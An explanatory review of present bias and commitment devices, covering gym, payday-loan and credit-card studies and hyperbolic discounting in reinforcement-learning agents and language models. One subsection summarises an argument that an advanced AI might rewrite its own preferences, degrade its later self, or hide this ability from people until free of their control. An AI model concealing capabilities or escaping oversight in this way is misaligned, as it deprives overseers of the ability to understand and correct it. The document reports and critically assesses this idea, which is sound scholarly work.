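A person might have a reason to commit to more exercise, and conceivably to less, but she can't sensibly want both at the same threshold. Yet about 21% of members chose both contracts at the 12-visit threshold, compared with the roughly 15% expected if the two choices had been unrelated. Members who chose one contract were therefore more likely than others to choose its opposite. This is what one would expect if some people find such offers hard to evaluate or tend to say yes.

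Members don't seem to have misread the questions. Those who expected to make many visits thought they were more likely to meet the condition for more visits and less likely to meet the one for fewer. Excluding people who failed checks of attention or understanding reduced take-up of the contract for fewer than 12 visits only from 31% to 30%.

Even random mistakes can greatly inflate take-up when few people want a device. If 5% of people want one and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing the option they don't want, 14% will accept the device, and about two-thirds of them won't want it.

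The researchers gave some members the 12-visit condition at random, regardless of what they had said they wanted. It added 3.5 visits over four weeks for those who had chosen the contract and 4.0 for those who had turned it down, so people who wanted the contract responded to it no more than people who didn't. Of those who wanted it, 35% missed the target. A 35% chance of losing $80 costs $28 on average, which is a high price for a few extra visits. After allowing for the health benefits, Carrera and colleagues estimate that accepting the contract left people $18.69 worse off, judged by their own long-run preferences. They calculate that paying every member $1.90 per visit would have produced the same average increase in exercise at less cost to society.

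The members still appeared inconsistent. On average, they expected to go to the gym 11.5 times in four weeks without an incentive, but those who received none went 7.2 times. The researchers estimated an average beta of 0.55, while members expected it to be 0.84.

The researchers also asked members what they would pay for a bonus on every visit, to find out whether members wanted to influence their own behaviour. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she will pay more than that, she probably wants the bonus to make her go more often. On average, members would pay $1.20 more than this benchmark for each extra dollar per visit. They expected the extra dollar to produce about two-thirds of a visit, so they valued each additional visit at about $1.80. This is modest but fairly good evidence that people want to change their future behaviour.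 Mistakes affect it less than they affect take-up, because people who value the bonus too highly can balance out those who value it too little.

Some members also learned how often they had been to the gym, and that earlier participants had overestimated their visits by about one a week. This information lowered their forecasts and raised the amount they would pay to change their behaviour. But it reduced take-up of the contracts for more visits by 8 percentage points, apparently because members with a more accurate view of themselves realised they might lose the $80.

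The participants were mostly well educated, and the researchers supplied the money. People may think harder about a contract that puts a month of their own savings at risk. But researchers could treat a single acceptance as proof that someone wants to bind themselves only if other samples were much less prone to error.

### What a deadline is worth

Outside experiments, few people buy pure commitment, and Laibson's 2015 paper explains why this may happen even if present bias is common. In his model, a person has a one-time task, such as joining a pension plan. The effort required varies unpredictably from day to day, and each day of delay causes a fixed loss, L. Before the first day, she can set a binding deadline that forces her to do the task that day.

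Suppose that the effort is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $40, with an average of $20. She discovers each morning how hard the task would be that day. If she waits, she loses L and still has the task ahead of her, at an expected total cost of V. Both come later, so beta reduces them. She therefore acts only if today's effort is below a cut-off

c = β(L + V)

She acts on a fraction c/40 of days, so she expects to miss 40/c − 1 days before acting, and the effort when she does act averages c/2. The expected total cost is therefore

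V = c/2 + L × (40/c − 1)

With L = $5 and a beta of 0.7, solving the two equations gives a cut-off of $14.68 and an expected cost of $15.97. Someone without present bias would have a cut-off of $20 and an expected cost of $15. Present bias therefore makes this person wait too long, but it costs her only 97 cents. She is better off without the deadline, which would cost her $20 on average because she would have to do the task even if the first day was terrible.

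The table gives the expected cost for different values of L. The partly naive person has a beta of 0.7 but expects it to be 0.85.

| Cost of each day's delay | No present bias | Beta of 0.7 | What the partly naive person expects | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $15.00 | $15.97 | $15.23 | $20 |
| $15 | $19.64 | $21.31 | $20.04 | $20 |
| $40 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20 |

When delay costs $15 a day, the deadline is worth $1.31 to someone who foresees her own behaviour. It would save the partly naive person about $1.70, because she expects to act sooner than she will, and so waits longer. But she thinks it is worth only 4 cents. When delay costs $40 a day, everyone acts on the first day, so a deadline is pointless. A person who fully foresees a beta of 0.7 wants one only if delay costs between about $10.80 and $37.10 a day. For the partly naive person the range is $14.80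 to $27.10, and a completely naive person never wants one.

With these effort costs, even someone who foresees everything would pay at most about $2 for the deadline. Laibson guesses that arranging and enforcing a contract might cost $5 in trouble and fees, which would be enough to eliminate demand. Consistent with this, when Augenblick and colleagues offered participants commitment for their tedious tasks, most accepted it when it was free, but demand fell sharply at even a small price.

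How much people lose by procrastinating depends on the task. Someone who puts off filling in a form for a few days loses very little, but a smoker or heavy drinker who puts off quitting for twenty years may lose a great deal. Perhaps this is why some of Schilbach's drivers would pay for commitment and most other people won't. Laibson leaves open how many realistic situations would make commitment valuable.

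Carrera and colleagues found that uncertainty has a similar effect under broader assumptions. If the effort of going to the gym is uniformly distributed and outweighs the benefit at least 20% of the time, nobody who expects her beta to be 0.8 or more should want any contract that fines her for not going. With this much uncertainty, people who think they are more present-biased should want such contracts even less, because they expect to pay the fine more often.

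### Reading acceptance and refusal

Accepting a device doesn't prove present bias. A consistent person may want to protect her savings from relatives, or may like having someone come to collect the money. She may want a temptation removed because resisting it is unpleasant, as Gul and Pesendorfer's model allows. She may also be sure of meeting the condition anyway, or accept the device by mistake. Carrera and colleagues found that only 17 of the 33 studies they reviewed mentioned explanations such as confusion or a wish to please the researchers.

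The share of people who accept a commitment device often differs from the share who show present bias. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, 59% of participants accepted commitment when it was free, but only 33% had shown present bias in dividing up their work. Present-biased participants were more likely to accept. In Sadoff and colleagues' grocery-delivery experiment, the relationship was the opposite. About a third of customers committed to their orders, and those who had changed an earlier order were less likely to commit.

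Refusing a commitment device doesn't prove that a person's preferences are consistent over time. A naive person sees no need for a device, and a sophisticated one may find it too expensive or too inflexible. People who know themselves well may also refuse because they expect to fail, as some of the gym members apparently did.

The timing of the offer also affects how many people accept. In a large preregistered experiment published in 2026, Dykstra offered people a device that would bind them to a patient choice. Those who decided eight days before payday were 34% more likely to accept than those who decided one day after it. People's underlying preferences seem unlikely to change that much within a month. Dykstra's explanation is that people feel shortest of money before payday, and that this affects their decisions about the future. Whatever the reason, a researcher who made the offer on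 only one of these dates would misjudge how many people want commitment.

People can also end up bound without having wanted to be. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, argues that even naive people may choose organisations whose members have done well in the past. An employee might join a firm because its retired staff seem comfortable, without realising that they are comfortable because the firm locked up part of their pay. She would have turned down the same restriction if somebody had offered it to her as a commitment device.

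An offer can also be effective despite low take-up. In another 2026 experiment, Dykstra and two colleagues made it harder for some of 27,227 people to sign up for a carpooling service run with an American state's transport department. The extra effort reduced sign-ups by 25%, but people who faced it took 1.6 times as many shared trips per week over the next four months. The researchers could attribute only part of this increase to the loss of less committed users. They suggest that the initial effort encouraged people to follow through, even though nothing stopped them from driving alone.

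## Records of saving, borrowing and gym use

In commitment trials, people choose from options that researchers designed. Billing records and household surveys show what people do with their own money over months or years, often for higher stakes than in the trials. But nobody asked these people the same question twice or varied one delay at a time. Researchers can see what people did, and usually have to make assumptions about how much effort it took and what they had expected.

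### Why dates alone aren't enough

In the previous section's deadline example, each day of delay costs $5, and the cost of the effort is spread evenly between $0 and $40. Someone with a beta of 0.7 who foresees her own behaviour then has a 37% chance of finishing on any given day.

A second person has no present bias, and her effort is worth $5 on 37% of days and $29 on the rest. On a $29 day, she expects waiting for a $5 day to cost about $18.50 ($13.50 for delay and $5 for effort), so she waits. Both people have the same cost of delay, and their effort has almost the same average and variance. Each also has a 37% chance of finishing each day, so their finishing dates can't show which of them is present-biased.

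Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, proved a general version of this for tasks with a deadline. If the unseen costs and benefits come from the same distribution every day, and people become no less likely to finish as the deadline approaches, any beta and delta can explain the dates on which they finish. The paper's 2019 version shows that a consistent person can fit the dates even if the researcher knows the average and variance of the net benefit. An estimate of beta then depends on what the researcher assumes about the rest of the distribution.

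Researchers can do better if they find circumstances that change the later consequences of a choice but not the immediate ones. According to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020), this is usually enough to determine beta and delta in principle. But the estimates are imprecise because such comparisons capture preference reversals poorly. The most informative studies therefore also use data other than dates, such as the contracts people turned down or their own predictions.

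### Paying $17 for a $10 visit

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, studied 7,752 members of three New England health clubs that recorded visits electronically. At the two larger clubs, members could pay $70 to $85 a month on a contract that renewed automatically until they cancelled. They could also pay ten months' fees for a one-year contract that then expired, or buy ten visits for $100. At $10 a visit, an $80 monthly fee saves money only for someone who goes more than eight times a month.

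The 866 monthly members who paid at least $70 without a subsidy went to the gym 4.4 times a month in their first half-year, at an average cost of $17.27 a visit. Four-fifths of them would have saved money with ten-visit passes. Those who joined early enough for the researchers to follow them longest lost an average of $614 over their whole membership. The 866 were a minority of monthly members, since many employers paid part of the fee. Across all monthly members, the cost to the member was only $10.35 a visit.

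Members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, which cost them $187. For a fifth of monthly members the gap was at least four months, although they could cancel by letter or in person. Monthly members were 17% more likely than annual members to be enrolled after 14 months, even though they had paid extra to be able to cancel at any time.

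DellaVigna and Malmendier infer that members were overconfident about how often they would go to the gym and how soon they would cancel. Someone who expects to go nine or ten times a month should choose the monthly contract, and someone who expects to cancel promptly has little reason to worry about automatic renewal. In a survey at a shopping mall, 48 gym users expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, but the clubs' members averaged 4.17 visits a month. These were different people, so the comparison is only suggestive, but Carrera and colleagues later compared members' forecasts with the same members' attendance and found the forecasts overoptimistic.

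### Forgetting, fees and sales pressure

Forgetting to cancel could explain why people kept paying for months without visiting, but not why they chose an expensive contract or expected to go so often. People who knew they were forgetful should also have avoided a contract that renewed automatically.

The nuisance of paying by the visit is an even weaker explanation. Buying a ten-visit pass meant filling in a short form, and DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that for this explanation to hold, a member would have to be willing to pay more than $70 to avoid those few minutes.

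A sophisticated member might choose a flat fee to encourage herself to exercise, since each visit then costs nothing extra. But she wouldn't take two months to cancel after she stopped going, because a contract at $70 a month would waste $2.33 a day. DellaVigna and Malmendier assume that on one day in five, cancelling would take no more than $10 worth of effort. A member without present bias would then cancel within about four days on average, and a sophisticated one with a beta of 0.8 within about five.

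A naive member can delay much longer. Suppose cancelling would save her $1 a day and takes effort worth about $15, varying by a couple of dollars from day to day. With a beta of 0.7, cancelling tomorrow always seems about 30% less unpleasant than cancelling today, and she believes she will do it soon. She therefore cancels only when the effort falls below about $10.80. That happens on fewer than 2% of days, so she takes about two months, as the real members did.

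This match holds only if the effort varies little from day to day. If it varied much more, an easy day would come sooner and the predicted delay would be too short. The beta of 0.7 therefore shows that naive present bias could produce the records, but it isn't a measurement of the members' preferences.

Sales pressure is harder to rule out. Some members learned from their health insurance plan that they could pay $6 per visit, yet those who took the monthly contract paid an average of $10.31 per visit. They presumably knew about the cheaper option, but staff could still have talked them out of it.

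Even without present bias, members might also have underestimated how busy or tired they would be. DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that overconfidence about future efficiency would lead to the same predictions as overconfidence about self-control. Ericson and Laibson list the relative importance of these explanations as an open question. The gym records are therefore good evidence that people misjudge their future behaviour, but weaker evidence that their preferences are inconsistent.

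### Card debt and a house

Many American households owe money on credit cards while owning a house or a pension. In *A Debt Puzzle* (2001), Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman noted that over 60% of households with cards were paying interest on them. A household that does both looks very impatient when it pays a high rate to spend now, but patient when it saves for decades at a lower return.

Laibson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*, looked for a single discount function that would produce both. They used surveys from 1995 to 2013 of households that had a credit card and whose head had finished high school but not college. In their model, card debt cost about 11% a year after adjusting for inflation and bankruptcies, while hard-to-sell assets returned 5%.

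They simulated thousands of households from age 20 and looked for the preferences that best reproduced the survey data. They estimated a beta of 0.53 and a delta of 0.99 per year. The table compares this version with the best-fitting exponential one and gives wealth as a multiple of average annual income at that age.

| Pattern | Surveys | Beta 0.53, delta 0.99 | Beta 1, delta 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
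| Share with card debt, ages 21–30 | 64.0% | 60.5% | 30.9% |
| Share with card debt, ages 51–60 | 50.3% | 47.5% | 25.7% |
| Wealth of those with card debt, ages 51–60 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Wealth of those without card debt, ages 51–60 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 5.4 |

Wealth provides most of the information about delta. Money in a house or pension mostly pays for consumption many years away, and a small change in delta has a large effect over that time. A reward 20 years away keeps 83% of the weight of a reward next year if delta is 0.99, but only 14% if delta is 0.90. Beta doesn't affect this comparison, because both dates are in the future.

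Card debt helps to determine beta. A household that discounted at only 1% a year would seldom want to borrow at 11%, but a beta of 0.53 makes the loan attractive by giving next year's satisfaction only about half the weight of this year's. When Laibson and colleagues left the card-debt figures out of the estimation, beta rose to 0.76 and the model produced too little borrowing. Using only those figures gave a beta of 0.48 and too little wealth in the model.

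The exponential version of the model produced only about half the observed share of borrowers, even though it allowed for bad luck. A consistent household might buy a house in good years and use its card after losing a job, because selling the house would be slow and costly. The model accounts for this with unpredictable income and a cost of selling assets, which starts at nearly half their value at age 20 and falls to a quarter by age 50. Laibson and colleagues also let exponential households differ in patience, but this version still couldn't reproduce the wealth of households with card debt.

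The result depends heavily on interest rates. When Laibson and colleagues used 6% for card debt and 6.3% for the return on illiquid assets, the estimated beta was 1.04, which implies no present bias. Households with time-consistent preferences may also borrow at 11% if they expect their homes to gain value nearly as fast. The study therefore rules out ordinary income shocks as a full explanation only if card debt costs much more than households expect their other assets to earn.

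The model's "present" also lasts a year, whereas in experiments with snacks or tedious work it lasts a day at most. Laibson and colleagues suspect that shorter periods would bring beta closer to 1. Their estimate of 0.53 therefore isn't directly comparable with the betas of 0.70 to 0.79 in the three-day effort experiment.

The household surveys also don't show whether people foresee their overspending. A sophisticated household may put money into a house partly to keep it out of reach, as in Laibson's earlier theory, but a naive one may do the same because it doesn't expect to need the cash. The estimated beta was below 1 whether households were assumed to be sophisticated or naive.

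### Plans to pay off a card

Written plans give more direct evidence of inconsistency. In *Sticking to Your Plan*, Kuchler and Pagel (2018) used records from an online service whose users set their own targets for paying off credit card debt. Many users missed their targets. An unexpected bill could also make someone miss a target, so Kuchler and Pagel looked for signs of present bias in the users' other spending.

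Kuchler and Pagel measured short-run impatience by how much a user's spending rose when a pay cheque arrived. In their model, sophisticated people, who foresee their own impatience, react less to a pay cheque when they have more money available, while naive people don't show this difference. Users' plans better predicted how much debt they paid off if the model classified them as sophisticated. Among these sophisticated users, the more impatient ones also paid off less. Unexpected bills alone wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, though the classification depends on the model being accurate.

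### Borrowers who expect to borrow again

Payday loans are small loans due on the borrower's next payday, often with annual interest of around 400%. Most borrowers soon take out another. Hunt Allcott, Joshua Kim, Dmitry Taubinsky and Jonathan Zinman studied whether borrowers expect to do so, using a survey and state lending records for 1,205 borrowers in Indiana. J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions* summarises the results.

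Borrowers answered the survey just before or after taking out a loan. The researchers offered some of them $100, payable twelve weeks later, if they took out no more loans for eight weeks.

| | Expected to borrow again | Borrowed again |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 70% | 74% |
| $100 for staying out of debt | 50% | 70% |

Without the incentive, borrowers' average estimate of their chance of borrowing again was almost exactly right, but those who had taken out three or fewer loans from this lender in the previous six months underestimated it by 20 percentage points. Borrowers expected the incentive to reduce repeat borrowing by 20 percentage points, but the difference between the groups with and without it was only 4 points.

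The researchers also asked borrowers to choose between the $100 incentive and various guaranteed payments. On average, borrowers valued the incentive 30% more than they would have if they had been indifferent to risk and had no self-control problem. According to the averages in the table, borrowers expected a 50% chance of staying out of debt with the incentive and a 30% chance without it. Someone with no wish to change her behaviour would therefore value the incentive at roughly $40, since part of the expected $50 only compensates her for going without loans. A 30% premium raises this to about $52. Only 30% of those offered the incentive actually stayed out of debt, so it paid an average of $30.

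Risk can't easily explain the premium, because people who dislike risk would prefer a guaranteed payment to an uncertain $100. The researchers also offered a coin flip for $100 to measure attitudes to risk separately. When asked about motivation, 54% of borrowers said they would very much like extra motivation to avoid payday loans, and only 10% said they didn't want any. Together these answers are good evidence that many borrowers want to change their future behaviour. According to Laibson and colleagues, the study's estimate of beta is between 0.74 and 0.83.

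Inattention is a poor explanation for repeat borrowing here. A gym contract renews automatically unless the member cancels, but Indiana doesn't allow lenders to roll over payday loans, so a borrower has to repay one loan and then apply for another. Over-optimism about money can't explain it for the average borrower either, because she expected to borrow again. A continuing shortage of cash could still explain much of the borrowing, and a time-consistent person who was short of cash might predict her own borrowing just as well. The value borrowers put on the incentive is therefore better evidence of present bias than the number of loans they took.

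Payday borrowers predicted their own behaviour far better than the gym members did. Practice may be part of the reason, since a regular borrower faces the same decision every few weeks and can hardly overlook the result. The new gym members had no such experience at their club, and borrowers also predicted badly when they were inexperienced or faced an unfamiliar incentive. But the payday study didn't follow the same people as they gained experience, so the people who expected to keep borrowing may simply be the ones who became regular customers.

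## Artificial agents built with different discount functions

The designer of an artificial agent can write a discount function into the program and then compare the agent's plans with what it does, whereas economists have to infer a household's discount function from its debts and savings. Most designers use exponential discounting, which keeps plans consistent. Researchers built the hyperbolic agents in this section to imitate people or to find out how agents with other discount functions would behave.

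### A walk past the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulated people looking for somewhere to eat on a small street grid with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, prefers the cafe and takes the shortest route to it. The route passes a doughnut shop, and when she gets close she goes in. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

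The two programs differ only in how they predict the walker's later choices. Alice's program predicts that at the shop door the walker will still discount each option by its distance from where she is now. Beth's program resets the delay to zero at the door, because the walker will judge the options from there when she arrives.

Suppose that k is 0.1 per minute, the doughnut is worth 60, and the cafe meal is worth 100 but is ten minutes further on. Half an hour from the doughnut shop, Alice's program compares the current discounted values, 15 for the doughnut and 20 for the meal, and predicts she will walk past. Beth's program compares the values she will face at the shop, 60 and 50, and predicts she will go in. The direct route would therefore lead Beth to a doughnut, which is worth 15 to her now. A detour that reaches the cafe in 45 minutes makes the meal worth 100/5.5, or about 18, now,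 so she takes it. She would accept any doughnut-free route that reached the cafe within about 56 minutes.

If there is no detour, Beth may go straight to the nearer doughnut shop. But if she likes the cafe enough, she may correctly predict that she will resist the doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues used simulated walkers to study how to infer preferences from behaviour. In one test, a walker chose doughnuts on two trips and the cafe on one. A program that allowed for inconsistent choices gave a 59% probability that it preferred the cafe, while one that assumed consistent choices inferred that it preferred doughnuts. So even with a complete record of someone's movements, conclusions about their preferences can depend on the assumed discount function.

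### The agent that always starts tomorrow

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested several discount functions in a simple simulated world. At every step, the agent could take an immediate reward of 4 or move towards a reward of 1,000, which took six consecutive moves to reach and gave no reward on the way. The agent knew all this, so false beliefs couldn't explain its choices. It planned ten steps ahead and acted for 200 steps. The paper counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the plan made one step earlier.

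The experiment included eleven hyperbolic agents, with a steepness between 1 and 3. Ten never acted inconsistently, but all 200 actions of the agent with a steepness of 1.8 counted as inconsistent. At every step, this agent planned to take the small reward once more before setting out for the large one, so it never set out.

Lamont and colleagues report that agents with a steepness of 1.8 or less always took the small reward and steeper ones always went for the large one, although a steeper hyperbola should make an agent less patient. Their published formula doesn't predict this split. Even at a steepness of 3, it values the distant reward of 1,000 at more than 50, while ten small rewards total only 40 before discounting. Either the program used a different formula or its approximate search distorted the values. The simulation shows that a running program can procrastinate forever, but it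 is poor evidence about which steepness causes this.

A hyperbola can produce the same behaviour when the large reward is lower. Suppose k is 1 per step, the agent looks ten steps ahead, the large reward is 140, and collecting it ends the game. Setting out now is worth 140/6, or 23.3, because the large reward arrives after five steps. Taking one small reward first is worth 4 + 140/7, or 24, and taking two first is worth 23.5. The best plan is therefore to set out at the next step, but the agent then faces exactly the same choice.

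| Large reward | Set out now | Take one small reward, then set out | Take only small rewards | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 11.7 | Takes small rewards, as planned |
| 140 | 23.3 | 24.0 | 11.7 | Always plans to set out next, and never does |
| 1,000 | 166.7 | 146.9 | 11.7 | Sets out and collects the large reward |

The discount function is the same in every row, but it makes the agent abandon its plan only when the options are close enough in value for their order to change as time passes. At 20, the large reward is never worth the trip, and at 1,000 it is never worth delaying, so the agent keeps its plan in both cases. An agent that passes a consistency test in one environment may therefore fail in another.

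In Lamont and colleagues' simulations, an agent's total reward did not show whether it had kept to its plans. The procrastinating agent earned 792, and so did the less steep hyperbolic agents, which had planned to take the small rewards. Another agent weighted rewards by a power of its age, one of the consistent schemes that Lattimore and Hutter identified. It took small rewards for about 100 steps, gradually switched to the large ones as it became more far-sighted, and earned 15,412 without acting inconsistently. Far-sighted exponential agents were also consistent and earned 33,000.

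### Building a hyperbola out of exponentials

Lamont and colleagues' agent knew its world in advance. Most trained agents have to learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning, and the usual methods depend on exponential discounting. The agent estimates the value of its situation as the next reward plus a fixed fraction, γ, of the value of the next situation. Hyperbolic discounting has no such fixed fraction, because its discount rate falls as the delay grows.

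William Fedus and colleagues found a way round this in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. Their agent learns several exponential values at once, each with its own γ, and combines them. The method relies on the fact that

∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t)

so a hyperbola with k = 1 is the plain average of every exponential with γ between 0 and 1. A computer can only use a few of them. Ten evenly spaced values of γ, from 0.05 to 0.95, give a reward nine steps away a weight of 0.096, close to the correct 0.1. At 99 steps they give 0.0006 instead of 0.01, because almost all of them have faded to nothing. Fedus and colleagues therefore placed more of their values near 1.

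They first tested the method in a world where the agent chooses one of several paths. Longer paths end in larger rewards, but the agent faces an unknown risk of dying at each step. The combined values closely matched the correct hyperbolic ones, whereas values from any single exponential fitted badly. An exponential agent with a well-chosen γ still picked the best path. The agent makes only one decision, so it cannot abandon a plan partway through.

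The hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 Atari video games. Fedus and colleagues then trained another version that learned all the same values but acted only on a single exponentially discounted one, and it did nearly as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning to predict rewards over several time horizons, which probably helps the agent represent the game, rather than from acting on hyperbolic values.

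In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) found that the best horizon was 16 to 32 steps when an agent had to gather scattered rewards, but 128 steps when it had to reach a distant prize before a deadline. Their agent learns how much weight to give each exponential in each situation. It adapted well when the task changed, though some runs settled on poor weights. As with the Atari agents, the researchers measured scores but did not test whether the agent did what it had earlier planned.

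### Three meanings of "optimal"

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For an agent that discounts exponentially, the best policy is the one with the highest expected discounted reward, and the agent ranks policies the same way at every step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that other discount functions don't give a single answer to which policy is best.

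Their example is an agent that can buy a gym membership at a cost of 1 or go home. If it buys the membership, it can exercise at the next step, at a cost of 16, and get a benefit of 30 the step after. The agent weights a cost or benefit t steps away by 1/(1 + t). At the start, buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than the 0 from going home. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

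An agent with a resolute policy buys the membership and exercises, while one with a naive policy buys it but then goes home instead of exercising. An agent with a sophisticated policy predicts that it would go home, so it never buys the membership. Each policy is optimal in a different sense, and Skalse and Abate prove that the three coincide when discounting is exponential. They also prove that, for any discount function, all three kinds of policy exist in every task that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps.

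A resolute agent may need to track elapsed time. If it reaches the gym one step after the start, the original weights make exercising worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, so it exercises. If it starts at the gym, exercising is worth −1, so it goes home. Only the elapsed time differs. Fedus and colleagues' agent doesn't track elapsed time. Its policy is static, so it can't represent preferences that change as time passes, and *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* criticises their method for this reason.

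Cao and Wang (2026) write in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* that most learning methods for non-exponential discounting aim for the plan that looks best at the start. They instead seek sophisticated policies, where the agent cannot gain, by its preferences at any step, from deviating at that step if it will follow the policy afterwards. In tasks without an end, such a policy may have to choose some actions at random. It can also be hard to find. A method that repeatedly improves the policy converges when discounting is strong enough, but in one of their examples with weaker discounting, it alternates between two policies forever. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on learning such policies in continuous time as very limited.

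A designer who gives an agent a hyperbolic discount function also has to choose how the agent treats its own future behaviour. Depending on that choice, one agent can go to the gym while another with the same discount function and rewards stays home.

### An agent that rewrites its own preferences

A sufficiently capable agent might not leave that choice to its designer. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) argue that an artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at least comparable to a person's, could have time-inconsistent preferences and still be rational in the economist's sense, since its preferences at each moment can be orderly. If it foresaw the inconsistency, it would regard its later self as something like another agent with different aims, and try to control that later self.

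One method is to rewrite its preferences. Suppose that on Monday the agent weights rewards by 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay in days, and that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10, so it wants to wait. On Tuesday they will be worth 16 and 15, so it will take the 16. Miller and Yampolskiy propose that it change its weights to

1/(1 + t + m)

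where m is the time since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, exactly as on Monday. The agent waits.

The change works because t + m is the time from Monday to the reward, so each date keeps its original weight. The change also makes the agent steadily more patient, like Lattimore and Hutter's agent whose weights change with age.

The agent might instead bind its later self, as Ulysses did. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could reduce that self's intelligence or restrict its information, so that following the old plan would be safer than making a new one. This would be risky if the later self faced something the plan didn't cover.

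They also give reasons why an agent might not change its preferences, at least for a while. Its designers may have blocked such changes, or it may be directly averse to making them. It might hide the ability from people until it was free of their control. It might be too busy, since even a brief delay in expanding through space would put some resources permanently out of reach. And an agent that expected to travel near the speed of light would have no single clock for measuring m.

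A naive agent would see no reason to do any of this.

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that if an agent's preferences emerge unpredictably from its code, they "will almost certainly be time-inconsistent", because most ways of discounting are. This premise is correct when the weights depend only on delay, since only exponential discounting is then consistent. Even if the weights can also change with the agent's age, a list of weights chosen at random for each date would almost never satisfy Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency.

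But the conclusion also assumes that preferences emerge by something like a random draw from all possible discount functions. Training instead selects for behaviour that scores well, and many training methods have exponential discounting built in. An agent's preferences also need not involve delay at all. An agent that cares only about how many trees are alive in 2100 has no reason to change its mind as 2100 approaches. And an agent with an inconsistent discount function may never face a choice that reveals the inconsistency, as two of the three rows in the earlier table show. Miller and Yampolskiy give good reasons to think that an advanced agent could be inconsistent, but they don't give a good estimate of how likely that is.

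### Scoring an episode from its start

Whether training favours keeping to a plan depends partly on when the scoring starts. Many agents train in episodes, each a complete run of a task. Suppose a designer weights each reward by its step in the episode and scores the agent on the total. With hyperbolic weights, the gym agent scores 1 for buying the membership and exercising, 0 for going straight home, and −1 for buying it and then going home. Abandoning the plan scores lowest even though the discount function is hyperbolic.

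In general, a policy with the highest possible expected score from the start must still do the best thing by the starting weights at any later point it might reach. Otherwise the designer could raise the expected score of the whole episode by replacing the policy's behaviour from that point on with something better. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, prove that for episodes of known length, working backwards from the last step finds such a policy for any discount function that never rises with delay. The agent must be able to tell how much time has passed, unless discounting is exponential.

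Moghimi and colleagues also tested the idea on 50 Atari games. They note that Fedus and colleagues' agent restarts its hyperbolic discounting at every step, so it doesn't pursue a single fixed goal. Their own agent keeps the weights from the start of the episode, so the more patient exponentials count for more as time passes. The arithmetic is the same as for the chooser who learned from a promise's survival that the hazard was low. Their agent scored higher than the restarting agent in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. Some of that advantage came from having a clock. When the researchers gave the restarting agent a clock too, their agent scored higher in 33 games, with a median improvement of 8%. The scores come from three runs per game. They support the method but don't measure how often either agent abandoned a plan.

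We can infer that training will produce an agent that carries out its plans, but this has not been proven, because the proof covers only the highest-scoring policy and real training only approximates it. If a temptation is rare in training, giving in to it lowers the average score only slightly, so the agent may never learn to resist. The score also depends on results rather than on sticking to a plan, so if an agent plans to go to the gym and finds it closed, the best policy is to go home. An agent could even score well through good habits, without forming real plans.

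The score depends only on what happens during an episode, so two policies that act identically in every training episode get identical scores, however differently they would act in a longer task.

Where the designer ends an episode can also undo the benefit. Suppose the designer splits the gym task after the purchase and scores each part from its own start. The second episode begins at the gym, where exercising scores −1 and going home scores 0, so training favours going home. If the split comes between the exercise and its benefit, training favours going home even without discounting, because the episode includes the −16 for exercising but not the +30 that follows.

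We can therefore only guess how an agent trained on one-hour tasks would handle a three-week job. It might treat the job as one long episode and keep to its plan. Or it might act as if a new episode began every hour, with a horizon that keeps moving forward, like Lattimore and Hutter's agent that passed up one reward after another and never collected any. Either behaviour would be compatible with a perfect score in training.

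## Language models: stated patience and plan keeping

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict text and then to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. They don't program in a discount function, so any preference a model shows for sooner or later rewards is a by-product of training. To measure this preference, researchers offer models a choice between imaginary money now and more of it later, as psychologists do with people.

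### One thousand dollars now

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as the immediate $1,000. A hyperbolic curve fitted the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, closely, while an exponential curve fitted them badly. The hyperbolic fit improved with model size, and the exponential fit worsened.

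Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models "place considerable weight on future value". The shape of the discount curve isn't enough to show that, because the weight also depends on the discount parameter k. If a hyperbola and an exponential both halve a reward's value after one year, the hyperbola leaves a sixth of the value after five years and the exponential only a thirty-second. But if the exponential is set to match the same hyperbola at five years instead, it leaves 70% of the value after one year, while the hyperbola leaves only 50%.

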